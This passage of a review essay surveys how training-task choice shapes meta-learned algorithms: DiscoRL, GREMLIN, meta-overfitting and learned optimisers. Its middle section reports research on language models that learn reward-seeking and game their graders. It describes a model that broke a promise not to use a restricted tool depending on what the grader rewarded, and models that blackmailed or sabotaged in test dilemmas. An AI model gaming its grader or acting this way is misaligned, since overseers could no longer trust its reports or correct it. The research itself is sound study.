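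Transfer can also improve without better tasks. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate, on artificial inputs, an LPG rule that had been meta-trained on grid-worlds. The copy had a higher average score on Min-Atar, although it had seen no new tasks. With a copy of the same size, the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that imitation smooths out some of the original's overfitting.

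Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model to propose replacements for one part of PPO, starting from PPO's own formula. These proposals did worse than the learned versions on the training environments but better than all of them on new ones. They attribute this to the proposals' similarity to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks. A rule that starts close to a good general algorithm needs informative tasks less. However, they meta-trained each rule only once, and they tuned the settings of the language model's starting algorithms separately for each environment, including the test environments.

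### DiscoRL and the case against curation

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) applies the same basic idea with far more computing power and far harder training tasks. Each agent outputs its action probabilities and a set of extra predictions with no fixed meaning. The shared meta-network takes in these outputs, along with the agent's actions and rewards, and produces targets for the probabilities and the predictions. The agent then changes its weights to move its outputs towards the targets.

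The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Nobody specified what the extra predictions should mean, but by the end of meta-training they carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

New agents that learned with Disco57, the version of DiscoRL trained on 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. (The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games cannot dominate the average.) ProcGen, DMLab-30 (a set of three-dimensional tasks), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban provide stronger evidence of generality because none of them was in Disco57's training. Across its benchmarks, DiscoRL either beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them.

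Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the training set, for a total of 103 environments. The new rule, Disco103, performed better than the earlier rule on benchmarks that neither had trained on. Like the three sets in the LPG study, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The 46 additional environments increased the number of tasks, but they were also harder and of new kinds, so any of these changes could explain the gain.

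Another DiscoRL experiment replaced the 57 Atari games with 57 grid-worlds, and the resulting rule was much weaker. The number of training tasks was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. A closer match between training and test tasks could explain part of it, since Atari games have more in common with other video games than grid-worlds do. The grid-worlds may also have been too simple to reward a sophisticated rule, which would make them uninformative for DiscoRL even though similar ones had been useful for LPG.

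Oh and colleagues nevertheless remark that they did not need to curate their environments carefully. Game designers and researchers had already done much of the curation before the DiscoRL team began. The designers built the Atari games so that a beginner could make progress and a good player would still find them hard, and researchers later adopted the games as a benchmark because they pose varied problems for learning agents. Selecting the levels made a large difference in GROOVE, but GROOVE selects from the output of a random generator, and most of that output is trivial, impossible or repetitive.

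GROOVE's results point in the same direction, since the advantage of selected levels over random ones shrank as the sets grew. A team with a large pool of good tasks may gain little from ranking them. But the weak rule learned from 57 grid-worlds shows that DiscoRL does depend on the content of its training tasks. The remark is best read as meaning that a standard benchmark was good enough. It does not show that selection would have added nothing, which would require comparing DiscoRL with and without selection.

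Research on language-model agents that design learning algorithms gives some support for simply adding random tasks. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's prompt over 30 rounds, using between one and 30 randomly generated design problems. With 30 problems instead of one, the agent's rating rose from 965 to 1,067 on new problems from familiar fields and from 983 to 1,024 in fields absent from the tuning. The number of rounds was fixed, so extra practice cannot explain the gain, but the margins of error overlap in the unfamiliar fields. They leave for future work whether choosing hard but learnable problems would do better than random sampling.

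### Random games as training tasks

If games do not need human designers, the supply of training tasks is practically unlimited. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to meta-train a DiscoRL-style rule on games made of random neural networks. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers. A random network determines how the state changes after each of four possible actions, and every episode lasts 128 steps. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, whose hidden strategy the agent has to discover. The other half is a third random network's score for the resulting state.

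Most random games of this kind might be worthless for training, so Gaspard screened them. He trained a standard algorithm, Double DQN, twice on each candidate. A game passed only if both agents clearly beat the best single repeated action and the best repeating pattern of actions. He chose 16 of the first 48 games to pass, half of them for the size of Double DQN's advantage. Like algorithmic regret, the screening uses a standard algorithm to show that there is something to learn. But it compares that algorithm with simple action patterns rather than with the rule being trained, and it happens only once, before meta-training begins.

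The finished rule, GREMLIN, did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested: the 16 training games, four random games that had passed the screening but weren't used in training, and six games designed by people. On the four unused random games, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm closely related to the one used for screening. The games designed by people were harder for it.

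| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Each score is the average of five agents on one game, and higher is better. Individual agents' scores varied a lot. On Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average.

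GREMLIN lost to DQN on all six games and to Disco103 on five. On the 16 random training games, however, it had a higher average than Disco103 on nine, so each of these two rules tended to do better on the kind of game it had trained on. The comparison also favours GREMLIN in one respect, because agents in these tests learned for 4 million steps and Disco103 may not be made for such short training. DiscoRL was meta-trained with agent lifetimes of at least 20 million steps, and GREMLIN with lifetimes of a million or less.

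Gaspard suggests that the random games may lack some of the learning problems found in the human-designed ones. The random games give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps, so an agent rarely has to plan far ahead. In Acrobot, by contrast, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. GREMLIN's agents almost never did this in their first 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned it by the end.

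Too little training could explain the gap just as well. GREMLIN learned from 225 million steps of experience, about 1/150 of the 34 billion that Disco57 needed to reach its best rule. Gaspard did only one meta-training run and lacked the resources to repeat it with unscreened games. Random networks can evidently supply informative tasks, but it is still unknown whether the screening made them more informative.

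### A partner that is also learning

The games in ProcGen, DMLab-30 and the Atari benchmark can be random and difficult, but only one agent in them is learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs that test Disco103 on tasks where an agent has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning.

Disco103 coped surprisingly well with air turbulence in a robotics task as long as the two agents could adapt to each other. Its score stayed at about 0.30 however strong the turbulence became. When the experimenters cut off the feedback between the agents, the score fell steadily as the turbulence increased. Losing the feedback did the least harm to MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent version of PPO, more to OPEN, which learns only the optimiser, and the most to Disco103. The study links this order to how much of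 each algorithm was meta-learned, but three algorithms that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for that.

Pairs that learned together also developed habits that worked for the two of them but failed with other partners. Training the partners separately raised the task completion rate with an unfamiliar partner by about 10 percentage points. Meta-training on solitary games does not penalize such habits, because no training task replaces an agent's partner. This is a plausible explanation for the brittleness, but comparing finished rules cannot confirm it. Testing it would require adding learning partners to the training tasks and checking whether the brittleness disappears.

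The length of training also changed the ranking. Disco103 had lower returns than its rivals in navigation runs of about 130,000 steps, but overtook them when the runs were eight times longer, at 1.05 million steps. The shorter runs were less than 1% as long as the shortest lifetime in DiscoRL's meta-training, which did not reward rules for performing well so early.

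## Unintended solutions that the training tasks also reward

Meta-training selects strategies only by their results on the training tasks, so it can't favour the strategy the designer intended over another that gets the same results. For example, pairs of Disco103 agents developed habits that failed with other partners, possibly because no training task had penalised such habits.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. That works as well as looking for the coin during training, but it fails when the coin is somewhere else.

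A designer could prevent this by moving the coin in some of the training levels, but a few such levels may not be enough. Let s be the share of training tasks on which the unintended strategy fails, and d its average loss there compared with the intended strategy. Let c be any extra cost of the intended strategy on the remaining tasks, such as time spent looking around. The intended strategy has the better average only if

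$$s\,d\;>\;(1-s)\,c$$

Suppose a network can learn either to always run right or to look for the coin. Missing the coin reduces its reward by 1, and looking for the coin reduces it by 0.02 per level. If running right misses the coin in 1% of levels, it loses an average of 0.01 per level, compared with about 0.02 for looking, so running right is the better strategy. If it misses the coin in 5% of levels, it loses an average of 0.05, and looking is clearly better. If running right never misses the coin and looking doesn't reduce the reward, the two strategies tie, and even perfect training doesn't determine which one the network learns.

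### Memorising the training tasks

Yin and colleagues identified an extreme case in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020), where one function fits all the training tasks and the network ignores the examples it is given. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) use cats and dogs to explain the problem. Each task provides a few labelled pictures and asks for the label of a new one. The designer wants the network to compare the new picture with the labelled ones. But if dogs have the label 0 and cats the label 1 in every task, the network can learn to recognise dogs and cats instead. It then can't use labelled pictures of foxes and badgers to classify a new one. When this happens in MAML, which learns starting weights for later training, those weights already solve every training task and the inner loop adds nothing useful.

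The remedy that Rajendran and colleagues favour is to change the labels. If dogs are 0 in half the tasks and 1 in the other half, the picture alone gives the right label only half the time. For random changes of this kind, they prove that

$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\varepsilon)$$

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the original label once the network has the picture, Y′ is the changed label, and ε is the random choice that changed it. In the example, the uncertainty rises from zero bits to one. The network can get the missing bit only from the labelled pictures, so it has to learn to use them. In a regression task, the designer can add the same random number to all the outputs, including the one the network must predict.

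Rajendran and colleagues tested how much shuffling matters by removing it from benchmarks that normally include it. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, MAML received one labelled picture from each of five classes per task, so guessing would score 20%. With fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels, accuracy on new classes was 30%. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 43%, and also mixing the classes freely, as is usual, raised it to 46%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the labels unpredictable rather than from varying the combinations of classes.

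Fixed labels don't always lead to memorisation, though. On Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters, MAML reached 98% accuracy even with fixed labels, if training stopped early enough. Rajendran and colleagues attribute this to having enough data. Memorising that many characters may also be harder than learning to compare them.

Yin and colleagues restrict the network rather than change the tasks, because shuffling is harder to apply to regression. They combine weight decay with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the network can infer from the new input without using the examples. Rajendran and colleagues report that this helped on a task of estimating an object's orientation, but that the right amount of restriction is hard to find. In their own experiments on such a task, MAML did substantially better without weight decay. They also report that changing the labels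 and restricting the network work well together.

Unpredictable labels force a network to adapt, but the way it adapts may still not suit new tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) calls this form of meta-overfitting "learner overfitting".

### When learning does not pay

Lange and Sprekeler (2020) show in *Learning Not to Learn* that ignoring the examples can be the best strategy for some task distributions, because learning has drawbacks too. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, treat ignoring the examples as a defect.

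Their agent chooses between two levers for a lifetime of T pulls. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payout that differs from task to task, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. Individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation σ<sub>l</sub>. So σ<sub>p</sub> measures how diverse the tasks are, and σ<sub>l</sub> how long it takes to learn one of them. The agent can try the uncertain lever n times and then commit to whichever lever looks better. The best n maximises

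$$-\,n+\mathbb E\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,\mathbf 1(\hat\mu>0)\big]$$

where μ is the lever's true average and μ̂ the agent's estimate of it. The first term is the expected cost of the trial pulls, and the second is the expected gain from switching to the uncertain lever when it looks better.

If payouts have no noise, a single pull reveals everything, and the formula gives the following values for trying the lever once.

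| σ<sub>p</sub> | Tasks in which the uncertain lever is better | Lifetime | Expected gain from trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 100 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1,000 | +3.2 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 10 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 100 | +7.2 |

When the gain is negative, the agent should always pull the safe lever, so it never learns what the other lever pays. Noisy payouts can have the same effect. For example, if σ<sub>p</sub> = 1, the lifetime is 100 pulls and the payouts have a standard deviation of 10, even knowing the other lever's true average from the start would be worth only about 8.3. At most eight trial pulls could therefore be worthwhile, and eight pulls this noisy reveal almost nothing about that average.

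Lange and Sprekeler then meta-trained LSTM networks on many combinations of diversity and noise. To measure how much each network explored, they tested it on tasks where the uncertain lever was always worse and counted how often it pulled that lever. The networks' behavior closely matched the theory. A sharp boundary divided the combinations that produced networks that explored and learned from those that produced networks that always chose the safe lever, even in tasks where the other one was better. Longer lifetimes moved the boundary, so that learning earned more reward than not learning in more of the distributions.

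Near the boundary between task distributions that favour learning and those that don't, the outcome also depended on a network's starting weights. When the researchers trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on a distribution that slightly favoured learning, some learned to explore, but many never tried the uncertain lever. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. A designer who trains one network and finds that it ignores its experience therefore can't tell from that run alone whether the task distribution favours learning.

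Task diversity alone is therefore not enough to produce a system that learns. A system trained on a wider range of tasks can still end up with fixed behaviour if the episodes are too short, and longer episodes would then help more than extra tasks. Lange and Sprekeler also warn that a strategy meta-trained for one lifetime length may not suit another.

### Rules and the patterns they leave behind

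Fixed behaviour is fairly easy to detect because it doesn't change with the data, but it is harder to tell whether an agent that adapts is using the structure the designer built into the tasks. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, by Kumar and colleagues, tests this with a tile game. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid with one red tile showing and has to uncover the rest of the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. A grammar arranges the red tiles into chains, trees or loops, and each board is one task.

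An agent might learn the grammar, or which tiles tend to be red when certain others are. The researchers distinguished these possibilities using null boards, which match the statistics of the grammar's boards but don't follow its rules. To make the null boards, they trained a network to predict a hidden tile from the others, which it did with about 99% accuracy. They then started from random boards and redrew them tile by tile according to the network's predictions, going over each board 20 times. Simple statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles have the same colour, did not differ significantly between the null boards and the grammar's boards.

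The agents trained for a million episodes and did reasonably well on new boards from the grammar, but they did better on the null boards, while people did better on the grammar's. Without the null boards, the agents' performance could have been mistaken for evidence that they had learned the grammar's rules. The null boards that obeyed the grammar by chance are more telling, because people did significantly better on these than on other null boards and the agents did not. In one example with a chain, people followed the chain's direction once they had recognised it, while agents kept uncovering blue tiles beside it.

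Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight rules, including symmetry, copying and zigzags, in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023). People beat the agents on boards from seven of the eight rules, but the agents beat people on the statistically matched boards. In the first study, people had done better on both kinds of board.

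The matched boards come from what a neural network learned about the originals, so they may suit neural networks in particular. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the boards carry that network's biases. This could explain why agents do well on matched boards, but it is harder to see how it would explain why they did not benefit when a null board happened to follow the rules.

In the tile game, unlike the coin example, the tasks do favour the intended strategy, since a player who follows the chain uncovers fewer blue tiles and scores higher. The agents still relied on statistical patterns, and the first study attributes this to the network's own biases. Adding convolutional layers, which make spatial patterns easier to pick up, improved the network's scores but made its use of the rules even less like people's. So it isn't always enough for the intended strategy to score best on the training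 tasks, because the network also has to be able to find it.

### Language models and their graders

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning in many environments, such as coding problems with automatic tests. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles meta-training because one set of weights has to do well on average over a distribution of tasks. But a meta-trained system scores well by learning something from a task's data, while a language model can score well by solving the problem without learning anything along the way. A language model also starts with habits from its training text, and these affect which strategies it tries first.

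The problem of unintended strategies carries over despite these differences. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general claim that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets the pattern selected, and that how likely the pattern was beforehand also matters. One pattern that should do well in almost any training environment is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model can look identical.

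Højmark and colleagues give a simple example in which the instruction conflicts with what the grader rewards. They asked a model in training for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4.

Such episodes show that reward-seeking exists but are a poor way to measure it, partly because a model may distrust claims in its prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

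$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses feature f when it believes that the grader G wants f and the other authority D wants the opposite. The second is how often it uses f when those beliefs are swapped. If a model uses list comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority is important because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might change its style on the assumption that users had the same taste.

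The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When neither of the competing authorities was the grader, the gap stayed small and changed less. The model's honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

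As a check, they measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat their graders. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

This is fairly strong evidence that the run made o3 more responsive to graders, but the effect may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes reward-seeking.

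### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training without causing success, as long as it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\text{transmission}$$

Here z is how strongly a response shows the trait, w is how much training reinforces that response, and bars denote averages. The transmission term covers changes in the trait not due to selection. Suppose 10% of a model's responses mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50%. If training reinforces responses in proportion to their success, the first term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.51, or about 0.018. The share of responses that mention the grader rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round and keeps growing while the advantage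 lasts.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked three internal features of a model while it trained on school mathematics problems. At the start, one feature was positively correlated with reward, one negatively, and one hardly at all. This initial correlation indicated the direction in which selection moved a feature, but not how far or by what exact course.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to predict that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

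Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten attempts if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 in both cases, if practice in one environment carries over fully to the others.

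*Physics of RL* examines the dynamics in more detail with a toy model of training. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the trained model has a separate skill level for each approach. Both skills can eventually become perfect. Each improves faster the more often the trained model uses it, and some of the improvement transfers to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it starts out more effective or because its skill improves faster. Adding environments strengthens the transfer, so with enough of them, even a model that is initially very unlikely to reason about reward may end up doing so. On logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed rises roughly linearly as the initial probability falls.

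The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. Either assumption could be false. *Physics of RL* calls some of its simplifications unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing for a reward-seeker's performance on it. The objection that seems to merit the most attention came from a commenter on the post, who pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every broadly useful skill, including those developers want. In Raventós and colleagues' regressions, a longer list of tasks favoured a general method over memorised answers, which is a harmless case of the same effect.

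The o3 experiment compares stages of one run rather than runs with different numbers of environments, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test by giving a model a known tendency to reason about reward, training copies of it on smaller and larger sets of environments, and checking whether a weaker initial tendency is enough when the set is larger.

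### Training close to the test

When a model misbehaves in a test, the obvious response is to train it on similar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on the responses in which it behaved well.

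| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the response | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

A model that behaves well in a familiar kind of dilemma may have good values, or it may only have learned to avoid misbehaving in similar stories. Training on such dilemmas can't do much to separate the two. In the last row's data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data looks much less like the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data in which the model faces the dilemma itself. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. The production model Claude Sonnet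 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

A training task that is distant from the test is evidently of little use if the responses it teaches are mediocre. In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns reasons as well as actions from the data, and that reasons apply in more situations.

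They also tested variety more directly, in reinforcement learning. Their original environments were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request. They left the users' messages unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, where it does have tools and acts on its own. The effect was small but significant. A model trained only on plain chats can learn to behave well only in plain chats, and the extra tools make that a little less likely.

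### Blocking the reuse of old solutions

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaExp*, designed a whole set of training tasks around ruling out one unintended strategy. They want a language-model agent to learn from experience by keeping written notes, called skills, and using them in later tasks. The easy way to benefit from such notes would be to store old answers and copy them. Their tasks therefore come in families that have something useful in common but never the same solution:

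$$\mathcal F(z)=\{G(z,\xi_i)\}_{i=1}^{m}$$

A generator G builds each family of tasks by combining a factor z, which stays the same across the family, with details ξ<sub>i</sub> that change from task to task. In half of the families, z is a set of software tools, so notes on how a tool behaves stay useful while the data and the requests change. In the other half, z is a hidden sequence of steps, and everything else changes, including the tools and the subject. This resembles shuffling labels, since in both cases the designer varies whatever the system should not carry over from one task to the next.

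Li and colleagues built 1,000 families of five tasks each. A teacher model worked through each family from easy to hard, starting without notes and revising them after feedback. They occasionally inserted a task from another family, because applying every note to every task is also an unintended solution. They then trained another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 4,956 of the teacher's records. This is closer to meta-training than ordinary reinforcement learning is, because the records show how to improve from one task to the next.

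Li and colleagues tested the model on kinds of task that were not in its training, with its weights fixed and no notes to start from. As it gathered experience, its score rose by 8.5 points on SpreadsheetBench, 14.8 on AutomationBench and at most 2.3 on APEX-Agents. The original Qwen model got 2.2 points worse on SpreadsheetBench when it kept notes in the same way. The new model's gains remained substantial when training subjects related to the tests were removed. Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of blocking the reuse of solutions, though, because the new model also had thousands of examples of good note-keeping to learn from.

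### When more variety helps the wrong strategy

Suppose the designer of the coin game adds a thousand levels with new walls, colours and enemies, but leaves the coin at the right-hand end. An agent can no longer rely on a memorised route through each level, but running right still works in all of them. The added variety therefore removes memorisation as an unintended strategy while strengthening the strategy of running right. Moving the coin in a fraction of the old levels would have helped more. In the earlier inequality, variety helps when it raises s, the share of tasks on which the unwanted strategy fails.

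It is hard to see how any training task could penalize reward-seeking. A competent reward-seeker does as well as the intended strategy when the grader rewards what the developers want, and better when the grader makes a mistake. So d, the loss that is supposed to eliminate the unwanted strategy, is zero or negative on every task. Adding environments would then mostly weaken the narrower tricks that compete with reward-seeking.

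The argument is weaker for real models, which can misjudge what a grader rewards. *Physics of RL* assumes that the model can infer the reward, and it ignores penalties for long reasoning. An unpredictable grader or a penalty for long reasoning might therefore make reward-seeking less effective. Honest work is also a general strategy, and varied environments with accurate graders should strengthen it too. Which strategy becomes dominant may depend largely on what the model was inclined to do before reinforcement learning.

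Developers can influence that inclination. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and this cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but in environments meant to teach harmless behaviour. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and they say that making the rewards themselves consistent with the constitution remains an unsolved problem.

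## How training tasks are chosen by hand: the case of learned optimisers

A designer can only rule out an unintended strategy if they think of it first. Most task distributions are chosen for more ordinary reasons, such as which datasets are available and how long a task takes to run. Five habits are common in choosing tasks, and each biases the distribution.

| Habit | Usual bias |
|---|---|
| Reusing existing benchmarks | Favours whatever earlier researchers found interesting or convenient |
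| Setting parameter ranges by guess | Excludes everything beyond the guessed limits |
| Preferring tasks that run fast | Favours small networks and short runs |
| Removing tasks that fail | Removes hard tasks along with broken ones |
| Adjusting the design until a favoured test improves | Fits the system to that test, so its score overstates performance on new tasks |

DiscoRL reuses an existing benchmark, Atari games, and synthetic priors for tables rely heavily on guessed ranges. Work on learned optimisers shows all five habits, partly because each training task is itself a training run, which takes a lot of compute.

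### Toy problems and small networks

The best-known early learned optimiser, by Marcin Andrychowicz and others (2016), was trained on one kind of small network and failed on closely related networks. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues responded in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) by training an optimiser on varied artificial problems, none of which contained neural networks. Some were two-dimensional test functions from the optimisation literature. Others were simple bowl-shaped functions, logistic regressions on random data, or problems deliberately made noisy or slow. Each represented a difficulty they expected in real training.

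The resulting optimiser did about as well as Adam on small neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it trained two big networks stably for 10,000 to 20,000 steps and then stopped making progress. The loss of one network, Inception V3, settled at about 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among the classes.

The length of the training runs may explain why the optimiser stalled. The distributions that Wichrowska and colleagues used imply that an average run in meta-training lasted about 12,750 steps, which is roughly where the stall began. The optimiser also learned little from the later steps of those runs, because it had often solved the toy problems almost exactly by then. The researchers tried to fix this by adding noise to the weights during meta-training, but the optimiser trained with that noise still stalled on Inception V3.

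The training tasks contained no neural networks, but the optimiser's design still depended on them. Wichrowska and colleagues kept the features that improved results on a variety of test problems, and they chose the sizes of the optimiser's memory partly by how well it generalised to convolutional networks. Some knowledge of the target tasks therefore came from the researchers' choices instead of the outer loop.

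Three years later, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues published TaskSet, a collection of 1,162 tasks, in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020). Most of the tasks involve training small neural networks. The researchers designed 107 tasks by hand and sampled the rest with a program. They wanted problems common in machine-learning research, a choice they call "necessarily subjective".

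They started from a deliberately broad distribution and removed tasks that were too slow, contained errors or could not be optimised at all. The last criterion is risky, because the tasks that existing optimisers fail on may be the ones where a learned optimiser could help most. Still, some of the remaining tasks were hard, with fewer than 1% of the optimiser settings they tried coming close to the best result.

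In their experiments with TaskSet, Metz and colleagues used an ordered list of optimiser settings to try on a new problem, which is simpler than a learned optimiser. They were surprised that such a simple method needed more than 100 training tasks to get near-optimal results on held-out tasks. They also sorted the tasks by number of parameters, built a list from one size range and tested it on the others. Performance fell smoothly as the gap between training and test sizes grew, but a list built from an even mixture of sizes did well across the whole range. A list built without any recurrent networks was still about ten times as efficient on them as random search, and nearly as efficient as a list built only from recurrent networks.

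The same group then meta-trained an optimiser on about 6,000 tasks modelled on TaskSet. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* that they wanted tasks representative of large modern networks, but that training on those was infeasible. They instead used stand-ins whose training steps each took less than 100 milliseconds. Training on more tasks greatly improved performance on held-out tasks, which were also stand-ins.

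### VeLO's task sampler

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled up this approach. A program generates each task by choosing one of nine families, including image classifiers, language models and small learned optimisers, then a dataset and the details of the network.

Its simplest family consists of plain image classifiers with up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units each. The images are 4 to 32 pixels wide and come from one of five standard datasets. The program draws layer widths and image sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of these networks have at most 32 units per layer, and half receive images less than about 11 pixels wide. These limits look like sensible guesses, and they don't come from a survey of the networks people train.

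The program then modifies many tasks to add variety. These *task augmentations* include computing gradients with a delay, lowering the numerical precision and rewriting the network's weights in different units. Suppose the optimiser adjusts θ, while the network uses w = τθ. Dividing the starting value of θ by τ leaves the network's initial output unchanged, but training goes differently:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\tau\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},\qquad \Delta w_{\text{gradient descent}}=-\tau^2\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},\qquad |\Delta w_{\text{Adam}}|\approx\tau\eta$$

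Here L is the loss and η is the step size. With τ = 10, the same η makes gradient descent's steps 100 times as large. Adam's steps become only about ten times as large, because they hardly depend on the size of the gradient. The augmentation turns one network into many tasks that need different step sizes, but it adds no new datasets or types of network.

Training times in VeLO's distribution differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the researchers predicted each task's run time and accepted fast tasks more often than slow ones. If the program proposes a task with frequency p₀(T) and accepts it with probability a(T), the actual training distribution is

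$$p(T)\;\propto\;p_0(T)\,a(T)$$

Suppose the program proposes a fast task and a slow one equally often, and the slow one takes 1,000 times as long to run. If the program accepts each task with a probability inversely proportional to its run time, the two tasks use the same total amount of computing, but the slow one makes up only about 0.1% of the training runs. If users train both kinds of network equally often, the slow task should make up half of the runs, so it has about 1/500 of the weight it should have.

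Because losses differ so much in scale between tasks, Metz and colleagues rescaled the outer-loop gradient from every task to the same length before averaging. This also affects how tasks are weighted, since a task on which VeLO could hardly improve influences the update as much as one on which it could improve a lot.

Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The researchers then tested VeLO on 83 tasks. Without any tuning, it trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On more than 85% of the tasks, it also beat a more elaborate version of Adam for which they had tried 1,000 settings per task.

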